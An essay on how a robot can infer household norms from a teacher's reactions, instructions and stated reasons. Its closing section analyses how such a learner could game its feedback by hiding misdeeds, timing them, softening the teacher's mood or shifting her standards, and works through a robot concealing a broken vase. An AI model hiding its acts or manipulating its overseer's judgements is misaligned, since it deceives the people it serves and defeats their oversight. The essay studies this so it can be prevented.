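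The people involved in a punishment may come to disagree about it for the same reason. Radkani and Saxe speculate that authorities tend to be confident of their own motives, while the people they punish tend to be confident about what they did. A harsh punishment meant to show that an act was seriously wrong may then look like bias to the person punished.

If the designers of Ana's robot have given it a strong prior that any act which finds the bill is acceptable, her frowns may lower its estimate of her fairness more than they raise its estimate of the letter's importance. More frowns won't necessarily help. The designers would have to weaken the prior, or the robot would need evidence about Ana's motives from another source.

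### Learning how this teacher reacts

The calculations for Ana assumed her four frown rates were known. A robot new to her kitchen doesn't know them, and another teacher's might be quite different.

Cederborg and Oudeyer build this uncertainty into their formalism. They start from a simple problem and remove its simplifications one at a time. In the simplest version, the learner knows how the teacher turns her wishes into feedback and has to infer only the wishes, represented by a utility function *u* that gives each act in each situation a number. In the next version, the learner doesn't know how she produces feedback either, so it has several candidates for *u* and several for Ω, the rule that relates her feedback to what she wants, what is happening and what has happened before.

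The learner scores every pair of candidates against each new piece of feedback:

P(u, Ω | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | u, Ω, situation, history) × P(u) × P(Ω).

Adding up the results over all the candidates for Ω gives the probability of each *u*, and adding them up over all the candidates for *u* gives the probability of each Ω. This is the same calculation as for Ana's frown, except that the second unknown, Ω, can include her habits of praising and scolding as well as the effect of her moods.

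In one of their examples, a robot throws a basketball near the hoop and hears "good robot". At first it can't tell whether near misses count as successes. If it later learns that the teacher only cares whether the ball goes in, it can reinterpret the comment as praise for getting closer. This also changes how it should interpret similar comments about its next task.

As with Ana's silences, the robot can learn from acts she has judged openly. If she has told it that some jobs are fine and others forbidden, it can look back at how often she frowned at each kind, on good evenings and bad ones, and estimate her four frown rates instead of assuming them.

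The teacher's reactions may also come from several different habits. A learner that recognised which presses of the reward button were meant as consolation, for instance, could ignore them. A teacher can even give better information when she is in a bad mood. Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine one who repeats a demonstration only when the robot has irritated her, which happens mostly with tasks she finds easy. Those demonstrations would contain fewer mistakes than her others, so a robot that discounted everything she did while irritated would lose her most accurate demonstrations.

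The exact calculation soon becomes unmanageable because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of ways a teacher can vary. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore outline approximate methods in which the learner holds its estimate of Ω fixed while it improves its estimate of *u*, then does the reverse. They compare this to a robot that maps a building while working out its own location inside it.

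Alternating in this way can settle on two wrong estimates that support each other. If the robot starts by believing that Ana is bad-tempered, it will conclude that the letter was harmless, and then take her frown at a harmless letter as evidence that she is bad-tempered. Cederborg and Oudeyer propose tracking several pairs of estimates at once, which makes this less likely.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

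Cederborg argues that researchers can compare interpretations of a teacher because they know the system is meant to do what the teacher would like. The robot can't always make this comparison on its own by keeping whichever interpretation best predicts what Ana does, because very different interpretations can predict exactly the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour p(R) and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds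 even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do.

Applied to Ana, at least four accounts fit every frown she will ever make:

- She objects to opened letters, and when she is in a bad mood she frowns at harmless things too.
- She wants nothing at all, and frowning in this pattern is simply what she does.
- She wants to frown on exactly the occasions when she frowns, and carries this out perfectly.
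- She wants the opposite of what the sensible account says, and her behaviour systematically works against her wishes.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The second and third accounts add almost nothing to the behaviour, so they are close to as simple as possible. The fourth is the sensible account with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the sensible account.

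A sensible account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include that difference. They conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and support this with examples rather than a proof. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was a single character. But even without the conjecture, we can't use simplicity to tell the sensible account from its reverse.

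They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. The learner can't get these from observation alone. The table of frown rates already contains one such assumption, that Ana frowns more often at wrong acts than at harmless ones. If the robot swapped the labels "wrong" and "harmless" throughout, including in its priors, the new table would predict her frowns just as well.

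Few people would dispute that assumption, but the more detailed ones matter more in practice. When Ana was known to be in a bad mood, a frown gave a probability of 0.39, assuming that she then frowns at 60% of harmless acts. If the true figure is 30%, the probability should be 0.56. If it is 90%, the frown carries no information and the probability stays at 0.30.

People manage to interpret one another's behaviour despite the theorem, and often agree about who is being unreasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. The utility model of punishment may describe some of these assumptions, because its single account of selfishness, bias and justice predicted how participants, on average, interpreted a wide range of punishments. A robot could start from such a model, but it would have the same limits. People from different cultures also sometimes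 explain the same behaviour differently.

### When a real objection looks like a mistake

A robot that can attribute a reaction to the teacher's state can also dismiss objections that it should accept. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a similar danger with orders instead of disapproval. In their simulations, a person who knows what she wants gives a robot orders, some of them poor. The robot uses her orders to estimate her preferences, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

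The person is *noisily rational*, meaning that she gives a good order more often than a bad one, and a single number sets how often she errs. As in the punishment model, the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. A robot that has an accurate model of her and interprets her orders optimally does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly, and it does better whenever she is less than perfectly rational.

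The benefit can disappear if the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues first gave the robot a wrong estimate of how often the person errs. This doesn't affect the actions of a robot that chooses the preferences under which her past orders are most probable, because the wrong error rate scales its estimates of all her preferences by the same factor. A robot that also uses prior beliefs can go wrong. If it overestimates how often she errs, it gives her orders too little weight relative to those beliefs.

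Leaving out something the person cares about was the worse mistake. A robot with such a gap obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed somewhat more than necessary, but still learned to do better than a blindly obedient one. It is therefore safer for designers to include too many considerations than too few.

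Suppose the calculation for Ana has the same gap, so that the robot's list of things that can be wrong includes breakages, noise and dirt, but not reading other people's post. The probability that opening the letter is wrong then starts at zero, and no frown can raise it. The robot instead attributes every frown to Ana's mood. After five frowns in one afternoon, it is more than 99.9% sure that she is in a bad mood and has learned nothing about whether opening letters is wrong.

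Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect when its model lacks a consideration that matters to the person. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often its model, when fitted to a single order, would have recommended following that order. An adequate model should nearly always do so. If the robot's model doesn't, it probably lacks a consideration that matters, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when considerations were missing, and just as well when none were.

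The simulated person's errors were random, whereas a bad mood pushes Ana's reactions in one direction, so the results don't carry over exactly. The idea behind the check still applies, though. If Ana is in a bad mood, she should frown at other things too. If she frowns five times at opened letters and not once at the dusting in between, the robot should doubt that a bad mood is the cause and leave the post alone until it has a better explanation.

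### Separating the norm from the mood

Given some assumptions about how Ana reacts, the robot can look for evidence that distinguishes an objection to the act from a bad mood. After the first frown, without knowing her mood, the robot put the probability that opening the letter was wrong at 0.55. Each row below shows how one further piece of evidence would change this probability, using the same four frown rates.

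| Further evidence | Probability that opening the letter is wrong |
|---|---|
| She frowns at another opened letter that evening | 0.67 |
| She frowns at another opened letter on a different day, mood unknown | 0.77 |
| She frowns at another opened letter on a day when she is known to be in a good mood | 0.91 |
| She sees another opened letter on such a day and doesn't frown | 0.21 |
| She frowns at something harmless that same evening | 0.43 |
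| She doesn't frown at three harmless things that same evening | 0.73 |

Seeing Ana react to the same act when she is in a different mood is much more useful than seeing her react again in the same mood. Comparing her reactions across moods would also have exposed the false rule about vacuuming. But to make this comparison for opening letters, the robot would have to open more of them, and it shouldn't do that just to find out whether it is allowed to.

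The last two rows avoid this problem by using Ana's reactions to acts that the robot already knows are harmless, such as dusting, as an independent sign of her mood. Other signs could come from outside the lesson, such as a short night's sleep or a sharp tone on the telephone. The sign must not depend on the letter, because if the robot judges her mood from the frown it is trying to explain, it counts the same evidence twice.

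The robot can also wait and get a calm second judgement. It could show Ana the opened envelope the next morning, when she is rested, and watch how she reacts, without repeating the act on another letter. If she reacts to the envelope as she would to the act itself, an objection raises the probability to 0.91 and no objection lowers it to 0.21, as in the table. But she may feel bound to stand by last night's frown, and her second judgement would then be weaker evidence than in the table.

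A learner can choose its next act for the evidence it will produce. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's example, the learner tests whether a teacher's rewards track how good an act is or how much better it is than before by repeating the same act. If the rewards track quality, the second reward should match the first. If they track improvement, it should be smaller. Choosing the best test exactly is again too hard to compute, and the learner can't keep testing indefinitely because a bored teacher may stop answering.

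By the same principle, a good question is one to which the competing explanations predict different answers. "Are you annoyed?" is a poor choice because Ana may well be annoyed whether the cause is the letter or a bad day. "Are you tired?" is better, but even a completely reliable answer about her mood would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the letter by only about 0.11 bits on average. If Ana's answers the next morning are as reliable as her frowns are when she is in a good mood, the robot would learn more by waiting until then and asking about the letter itself. That would reduce its uncertainty by about 0.39 bits. It could also ask for her reasons, which would help it with letters it hasn't seen yet.

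All these methods give more weight to what Ana thinks when she is calm. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it is sometimes false. If Ana has found her bill by morning and is glad to have it, she may be calmer about the letter but also have more reason to excuse the robot for opening it.

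## From a few reactions to a general norm

Suppose the robot has ruled out Ana's mood. She is rested, she has looked at the envelope again, and she clearly disapproves of what the robot did. It still has to decide what to do with the next item on the table, and her disapproval fits several rules:

- Do not open this letter.
- Do not open other people's post.
- Do not open anything sealed.
- Do not look into anything private.

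All four forbid what the robot did, but they differ on almost everything else. The first would allow it to open the neighbour's next letter, the third would forbid it to open a jar of jam, and only the fourth would forbid it to read a guest's diary.

### Why reactions alone never single out a rule

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave this problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions, but if she meant "quus", she should have answered 5 this time.

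Looking at how she is disposed to answer doesn't help. Her dispositions cover only finitely many sums and include a tendency to make mistakes, so what she would say isn't always what she should say. Similarly, all of Ana's frowns so far fit the rule "opening other people's letters is wrong until the end of the month, and harmless after that".

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein solves this problem by appealing to the community. We say that someone is following a rule when her answers agree with those of her community. Philosophers still dispute this, but if it is right, then for a teacher considered on her own, there is no difference between following a rule and seeming to follow one.

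Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that a norm is not just a pattern of reward and punishment. Any finite series of punishments fits many regularities, so someone still has to say which one is the norm. A punishment can also be a mistake, which would be impossible if the pattern of punishments determined what was wrong.

These arguments concern what makes one rule the right one, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't need to settle. It needs only a limited set of candidate rules, prior beliefs about them, cases where the rules give different answers and, where possible, the teacher's reasons.

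### Narrowing the choice

The robot can learn a rule from a few reactions only if the set of possible rules is limited. Suppose it describes acts by five yes/no features: whether the thing is sealed, private, made of paper, addressed to someone else, and on Ana's table. That gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of act. A rule marks each kind as wrong or allowed, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. At Turing's limit of one bit per reaction, the robot would need at least 32 reactions to identify the right rule, so it would have to try every kind of act.

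Suppose the robot considers only rules that name a combination of features, such as "sealed and addressed to someone else". Each rule can require, exclude or ignore each of the five features, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. Eight well-chosen reactions from a teacher who never erred could then be enough. However, the robot could never learn a rule outside this set, such as one against opening anything that is *either* sealed *or* private.

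In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little narrow the problem differently, by having their learner work out from an expert's demonstrations which acts are obligatory or permitted in particular situations. The learner must take the obligatory acts, so it has far fewer possibilities to explore.

The robot needs prior beliefs to handle rules that no available evidence can exclude. For example, no reaction before the month ends can count against "wrong until the end of the month", so the robot can only give that rule a low probability from the start. Preferring simple rules does this, although Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't identify what a person wants. Simplicity helps more here because the candidate rules are short sentences in a vocabulary that the designers chose, but which rules the robot favors then depends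 largely on that vocabulary.

Contrasting cases do the rest:

| Act | "This letter" | "Other people's post" | "Anything sealed" | "Anything private" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the neighbour's next letter | allowed | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Opening a jar of jam | allowed | allowed | wrong | allowed |
| Reading a guest's diary | allowed | allowed | allowed | wrong |

Suppose the robot gives each rule a probability of 0.25 and, as before, Ana frowns at 80% of wrong acts and 20% of harmless ones. If the robot opens some jam and she doesn't frown, "anything sealed" falls to 0.08 and each of the others rises to 0.31. The robot shouldn't read the diary to find out more, but if Ana's nephew reads it and she frowns at him, "anything private" rises to 0.64.

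It also matters who chose the examples. Suppose Ana points to three letters to the neighbour and says "not these". The house contains ten such letters and thirty other private things. If she were picking at random from everything private, she would pick three letters only about once in 82 tries, so her choice strongly favours the narrower rule. Her frowns don't provide this kind of evidence, because the robot chose the acts she frowned at.

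### How people generalise from one teacher

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, a 2025 study in *eLife*, examined how people extend one teacher's verdicts to new cases. It used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject splits that leave them with too little, but they seldom reject unfair splits in their own favour.

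In the first experiment, 200 Americans recruited online played for themselves, then decided on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. One group's Teacher rejected only splits that gave the Teacher too little, while the other group's also rejected splits that gave the Teacher too much. Participants then played for themselves again.

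The second group had become more willing than the first to reject offers that favoured them. The gap was about 10 percentage points when the offer gave them 70 cents of a dollar, and 15 points when it gave them 90. They also rated these splits as less fair.

The researchers fitted seven models to the decisions that people made for the Teacher. The simple reinforcement learning models kept a separate score for accepting and rejecting each split. The model that fitted best instead estimated two facts about the Teacher, which it called "envy" and "guilt". It builds on a standard formula for the value of a split:

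value = own share − envy × (how much more the other gets) − guilt × (how much more I get).

Rejecting is worth zero. With guilt *g*, accepting 70 cents when the other player gets 30 is worth 70 − 40*g*, which is negative once *g* is above 1.75. Accepting 90 cents when the other gets 10 is worth 90 − 80*g*, which is negative once *g* is above about 1.13. So a learner that infers enough guilt to explain why the Teacher rejects 70 cents can also predict that the Teacher would reject 90, while a learner with a separate score for each split can't predict this until it gets the Teacher's verdict on that split.

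The second experiment tested this by giving no feedback on the 10:90 and 90:10 splits. The second group still became about 12 points more willing than the first to reject 90 cents. A robot of the first kind would keep a score for each envelope, while one of the second kind would estimate how much Ana cares about other people's privacy and apply that estimate to a diary.

*eLife*'s editors and reviewers rated the evidence "incomplete". Because both Teachers had definite views, part of the gap may come from the first group learning to be *less* troubled by unfair gains. A comparison with an indifferent Teacher would have helped to settle this. Participants also couldn't tell from the game whether the Teacher's dislike of generous offers was a norm or a quirk, but their own choices changed anyway.

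### How the kind of reaction hints at the kind of norm

How someone reacts may itself be a clue, if people respond differently to different kinds of wrong. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, looked for such differences in 26 American families. An observer filmed each family at home for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. The films contained 1,861 occasions when a mother tried to stop the child or criticised what it had done. Dahl's team sorted these by whether the child was hurting someone, endangering itself, or merely causing inconvenience, such as by spilling food.

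| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of occasions | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| Mother's interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Commands that were direct ("Don't hit") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother comforted or softened when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
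| Child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

Mothers were firmest about harm to others, even though the dangers to the child itself were more serious on average. Dahl suggests this is because hitting is hard to prevent with a baby gate, and because a child who hits someone feels no pain that would discourage it, so it depends on other people's reactions to learn that hitting is wrong.

These differences between averages are real, but each is weak evidence about a single occasion. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, hearing a direct command raises the chance that the child was hurting someone from 6.4% to only about 7.7%. Mothers are nearly as direct about spilled food, and children spill food far more often than they hurt someone.

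The mother's reasons are much more informative. Mothers gave a reason on 41% of occasions, about equally often for each kind of misdeed. When they did, they mentioned harm to someone else on 63% of the occasions when the child was hurting someone, and on 1% or fewer of the others. Hearing such a reason raises the chance that the child was hurting someone from 6.4% to almost 90%. Even the adult observers typically had to telephone the mother about 30–40% of the occasions to find out why she had stepped in.

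An opened letter doesn't fit any of the three categories well. Dahl left out disputes over property and breaches of convention, which made up 3% and 2% of occasions. So the study can't show whether mothers react differently to moral and conventional offences, a distinction the robot needs.

*Moral* norms protect people's rights and welfare, while *conventional* norms coordinate a group, like the rules of a game or a school uniform. According to research reviewed in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (Yucel, Hepach and Vaish, 2020), children as young as three judge moral violations to be more serious than conventional ones, and their wrongness to depend less on what an authority says. They also hold outsiders to moral norms, but enforce conventional ones only within their own group.

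Yucel and colleagues showed 66 children aged three or four and 64 students a video that ended with a woman reaching over to tear a picture or squash a clay model in front of another woman. The last scene was the same for everyone, but some viewers had heard earlier that the object belonged to the other woman, while others had heard that it belonged to nobody and that the game required a ruler or a block. At every age, viewers' pupils responded differently to damaging someone's property than to breaking a rule of the game, and viewers looked more at the other woman when the object was hers. She showed no emotion in either version, so viewers could not have learned the difference from her face.

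A picture of a torn envelope is likewise not enough for the robot, which also has to know whose letter it was. It could also ask Ana whether her permission would make it all right to open the letter. Ana can change her rule that the post goes on the hall table, but she can't give permission to read her neighbour's letters. Since he can, the robot can infer that the norm protects his interests.

Strong emotion can mislead a learner. Yucel and colleagues describe work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols in which adults treated breaches of convention more like moral offences when the breaches were disgusting. By age seven, children also judge an unfamiliar act more wrong if people describe the rule against it with feeling. If Ana gets furious about post left on the wrong table, the robot may mistake a household habit for a moral norm.

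### Taste or shared norm

Even an infant can treat an emotional display as information about one person's tastes. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, had an experimenter taste crackers and raw broccoli, making a delighted face at one and a disgusted face at the other. She then held out her hand and asked for more. Most of the children preferred crackers. The 18-month-olds tended to give her whichever food she had liked, even when it was broccoli. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers regardless.

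Katalin Egyed, Ildikó Király and György Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, found that 18-month-olds sometimes generalize one adult's emotional reactions to everyone. An adult looked pleased with one unfamiliar object and disgusted by another. If she had first made eye contact with the infant and greeted it, the infant later tended to hand the "good" object to a different adult who asked for one. If she had shown the same emotions without addressing the infant, the infant chose more or less at random for the new adult but still gave the original adult the object she liked.

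A robot could copy this rule. If Ana looks at the robot, says its name and shakes her head over the envelope, it would draw a general lesson. If she scowls at the envelope while she thinks she is alone, it would record something about Ana. But addressing the robot shows only that she means to teach it something, which might be that she personally can't stand torn envelopes. The infants were also learning about objects, and liking an object is different from thinking an action is prohibited.

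What other people do is more direct evidence of whether a norm is shared. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) models how people explain one another's behaviour by a mixture of desires and norms. A desire belongs to one person, but members of a group share its norms, so an observer can combine evidence from several people's behaviour to infer a norm. Suppose the robot thinks Ana's objection is equally likely to reflect a shared norm or a private taste. If a guest would frown at the opened letter with probability 0.8 if there is a shared norm and 0.2 if it is Ana's private taste, one frown from the guest raises the probability of a norm from 0.5 to 0.8.

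A robot that watches only Ana has no majority to copy, and young children may rely more on what most people do than on how people react. In Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker's *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (2014), three-year-olds watched four adults get a toy out of a box by a slow method and a fifth get it out by a quicker one. The four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference. Children mostly copied the majority's method, whichever reaction they had seen. Each group had only 11 children, and neither method did any harm, so the result may not extend to wrongdoing.

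Ana's reactions also can't reveal which wrongs she has learned to overlook. If she has always read her children's diaries without thinking it wrong, her reactions won't teach the robot that the diaries are private. Malle, Rosen and colleagues, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, therefore start by studying which norms the community holds and finish by having the community judge the robot's behaviour. A single teacher could still do most of the training between those steps.

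### Instructing as well as reacting

So far Ana has reacted to acts the robot had already chosen. She could also tell it what to do. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) asked people to teach a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting, either by instructing it or by evaluating an action it proposed. Of these people, 89.5% used both methods, switching between them depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it had been learning. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that the choice depended on the trust people were developing in the robot.

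*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports a similar pattern, in which people chose a method by how expert the robot seemed and how far it had progressed. It treats a set of norms as a reward function and learns that function from both kinds of teaching with one likelihood-based algorithm. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, set out such a method step by step:

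1. The robot keeps a weight *w* for each feature of a situation, such as the type of room it is in. The weights define its reward function.
2. It plans with these weights, which gives a policy π(a | s; w), the probability of each act *a* in situation *s*.
3. If the teacher names the right act, the robot adjusts the weights to raise log π of that act.
4. If she instead gives the act it took a score *f*, the robot adjusts the weights to raise *f* × log π of the act it took. A negative score therefore makes that act less likely.
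5. It plans again with the new weights.

Step 4 resembles COACH, but COACH adjusts the policy directly. In step 4, the robot instead changes its estimate of what is rewarding, so a correction in one situation carries over to every situation with the same features.

A small example shows why instruction can be worth the trouble. Suppose the robot can only open a letter or leave it, and it currently opens 90% of letters. Let *w* be the value it puts on opening. An instruction to leave the letter lowers *w* in proportion to the probability of opening, 0.9. A score of −1 for opening lowers *w* in proportion to the probability of *not* opening, 0.1, so the instruction has nine times the effect. Once the robot opens only half the letters, the two have equal effects.

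Hsiung and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers on a grid of 50 coloured cells. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden colours, but it didn't know at the start which colours were forbidden. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal more often. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation looked like the best compromise, although the proportions made a modest difference.

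The kind of evaluation mattered more. The robot learned well from a teacher who judged each act on its own merits, assumed flawless behaviour afterwards, and added a penalty for any violation. It learned badly from a teacher who judged each act against the robot's current habits, as the advantage model describes. With that teacher, a far-sighted robot reached the goal but broke many norms, while a short-sighted one followed the norms but rarely reached the goal. This matters outside the simulation because the trainers of virtual dogs considered the learner's past behaviour.

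In the 2022 paper on norm learning, teachers could also mark whole rooms as acceptable or not, instead of judging each step through them. The robot learned faster and performed better this way. Ana does something similar when she tells it to leave the neighbour's post alone, without going through the pile envelope by envelope.

### Reasons in words

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied how people mix judgement, instruction and explanation when they comment in ordinary language. In each of 104 pairs, one person, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent a chat message after every round. Plain evaluations, such as "not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds. About 34% contained a description, such as "I think yellow is bad",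 and only 6% contained a statement of what the learner should have done. Teachers mainly used descriptions at first and moved to evaluations as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues turn each message into a sentiment score ζ and a list **f** of the features it is about, and then assume that

ζ = **f** · **w** + noise,

where **w** holds the teacher's liking or dislike of each feature. An evaluation is about every feature of what the learner just did. A description is about only the features it mentions. Bayesian regression then finds the weights that best explain the scores.

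The torn letter had three relevant features: it was someone else's, it was sealed, and the robot tore it. Suppose each weight starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 10, the noise also has a standard deviation of 10, and Ana's criticism counts as −10 and her praise as +10.

| What Ana says | Someone else's | Sealed | Torn | Predicted score for tearing open her own letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad robot" | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
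| "I don't like you opening other people's things" | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bad robot", then "Good robot" when it tears open her own letter | −6.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2.5 |

After bare criticism, the robot spreads the blame evenly across the possible reasons, so it becomes reluctant to open Ana's own post. If the criticism includes a reason, the robot assigns all the blame to that reason. A contrasting case produces much the same result but requires two letters and two reactions.

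Sumers and colleagues paired new human teachers with three artificial learners, and all three learned. The best one, which also made inferences from what teachers left unsaid, did nearly as well as human learners. But the game had only a few colours and shapes, and the model already had the words for them, while a word like "private" is much harder to connect to anything a camera can see.

The best thing to say depends on how long the learner will be on its own. In Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), *How to talk so AI will learn*, a helpful speaker chooses words according to

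U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future,

where H is the number of choices the listener will make afterwards, U_present is how much the words help with the choice at hand, and U_future is how much they help, on average, with later ones. Suppose "leave that letter" is worth 1.0 now and 0.2 later, while "other people's post is private" is worth 0.7 now and 0.6 later. The instruction is better if the robot has one choice to make. From two choices on, the explanation is better.

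A listener can also infer H, how far ahead the speaker is thinking. If Ana is standing over the robot and says "leave that letter", she may be thinking only of that letter, and the robot shouldn't read much into her silence about the rest of the pile. If she says it on her way out for the weekend, she presumably thinks that letter is the one that matters. Sumers and colleagues' listener estimates H and the speaker's preferences together. This joint inference makes it less likely to go wrong when it has misjudged H.

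Language models can turn reactions into rules written in plain English. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from a record of which of two texts people preferred. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles and keeps those that best help a model reproduce the original choices.

This method might turn Ana's frowns into the rule "do not open post addressed to other people". She could read the rule and correct it, which she can't do with a table of weights. But a rule that reproduces all her past reactions may still be the wrong one, for the reason Kripke gave. The language model chooses among such rules partly by drawing on the human writing it was trained on. That brings in other people's views of what is wrong, which may correct Ana's quirks or override a norm particular to her household.

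### Feedback about feedback

A written rule isn't final either, because Ana may have worded it badly. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, starts from this problem in *Learning Normativity* (2020). His main example is language. People learn to speak correct English even though nobody has a complete definition of it and the speech they learn from contains mistakes. Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's agenda on the forum LessWrong, summarises it as saying that human approval is a sparse and imperfect sign of norms, but that the norms still convey roughly what a machine should do.

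Demski concludes that a learner should treat no level of feedback as final. For example, Ana frowns at the opened letter. The next day she tells the robot to ignore how she looked that evening, because she was worried about money. A week later she finds that the robot ignores every frown in the evening, and tells it that this isn't what she meant. The first reaction is about an act, the second about how to interpret a reaction, and the third about how to interpret such advice. Any of them could be mistaken, and a learner that treats none of them as final can allow for Brandom's point that a sanction can itself be wrong.

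The levels could go on for ever, and Ana can't comment on all of them. Demski proposes that the learner carry lessons across levels. If it discovers that Ana tends to overstate her criticisms of its behaviour, it can suspect that she also overstates her criticisms of how it interprets her. It would then have some idea of how to treat a kind of feedback it has never received.

This research agenda leaves open how to build such a learner. The designers still have to give the learner a starting point, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that they can't get all of that starting point from feedback. Letting the learner revise everything is also risky, because a robot could then reinterpret "leave my neighbour's post alone" as an overstatement. Ana could object only by making another comment, which the robot could also reinterpret.

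## When the learner can influence the reactions

The earlier calculations took Ana's frown rates as given. But the robot shares a kitchen with her, and what it does affects what she sees, how she feels and what she comes to accept. If her frowns become rarer, the robot may have stopped opening the neighbour's letters, or it may have found a way to open them that draws fewer frowns. It has at least four ways of doing that:

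- It can hide the act, for instance by pushing the torn envelope to the bottom of the bin.
- It can improve Ana's mood by bringing her tea before she notices the envelope.
- It can choose its moment and open the post while she is watching a film.
- It can change her standards by telling her every day that everyone reads the neighbours' post.

With the rates used earlier, Ana frowns at 80% of wrong acts on a normal evening and at 30% when she is half watching a film. If the robot opens ten letters during films, it therefore gets about three frowns instead of eight. Improving her mood with tea has less effect on her reactions to wrong acts. In the joint inference example, a good mood lowered her frown rate for wrong acts only from 90% to 80%, but for harmless acts from 60% to 10%. So the tea mainly makes harmless acts such as dusting more welcome, which is not a concern.

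The robot doesn't have to plan any of this. If it opens some letters at breakfast and some during films, and its learning rule strengthens whatever draws fewer frowns, it will gradually shift towards opening letters during films.

A robot trying to learn what Ana thinks can correct for the first three ways of influencing her reactions. If it hid the envelope, her calm face is not evidence, because she would have looked calm whether or not she minded. If it brought tea or waited for a film, it can take into account how often she frowns when she is cheerful or distracted. Her opinion of opened letters hasn't changed, and she would give it if the robot showed her the envelope the next morning.

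Changing the teacher's standards is different, because she would still give the new answer the next morning. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues describe a case like this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and learns to raise the score. It may make her easier to satisfy, for example by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings.

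### The broken vase

Suppose the robot breaks a vase while Ana is out. If it tells her, she reacts with −1 for certain. If it hides the pieces, she finds them with probability 0.2 and reacts with −3, and otherwise she doesn't react at all. On average, hiding the vase earns

0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6.

A learner that collects approval prefers −0.6 to −1, so it hides the vase.

Ana could react more harshly when she finds the pieces. Hiding is no longer worthwhile for the robot once she takes off more than 5 points, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. But this also gives the robot more reason to hide things well. If it learns to hide them so that she finds only one in twenty, she has to take off more than 20. She could also search more often. With a penalty of 3 points, she would have to find more than a third of what it hides.

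A learner that estimates Ana's norm leaves out the chance of discovery. It estimates how she would judge the hiding if she knew of it. She would rate hiding −3 and owning up −1, so the learner owns up even if she would never find the pieces. The times when she found nothing and said nothing don't count in favour of hiding.

The robot might estimate the figure of −3 from her reactions on the few occasions when she found something, or from what she has said about honesty in other cases. If she has never found anything and never discussed honesty, the robot has only its prior beliefs. It could also ask her, before it has anything to hide, whether she would want to know about a breakage.

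The outcome depends heavily on the details of the learning method. TAMER predicts the trainer's next reaction and skips moments without feedback, so it would average only the times when Ana found the pieces. It would rate hiding them at −3 and own up instead. This result is partly luck, and it happens only if Ana finds the pieces soon enough for TAMER to connect her reaction to the hiding.

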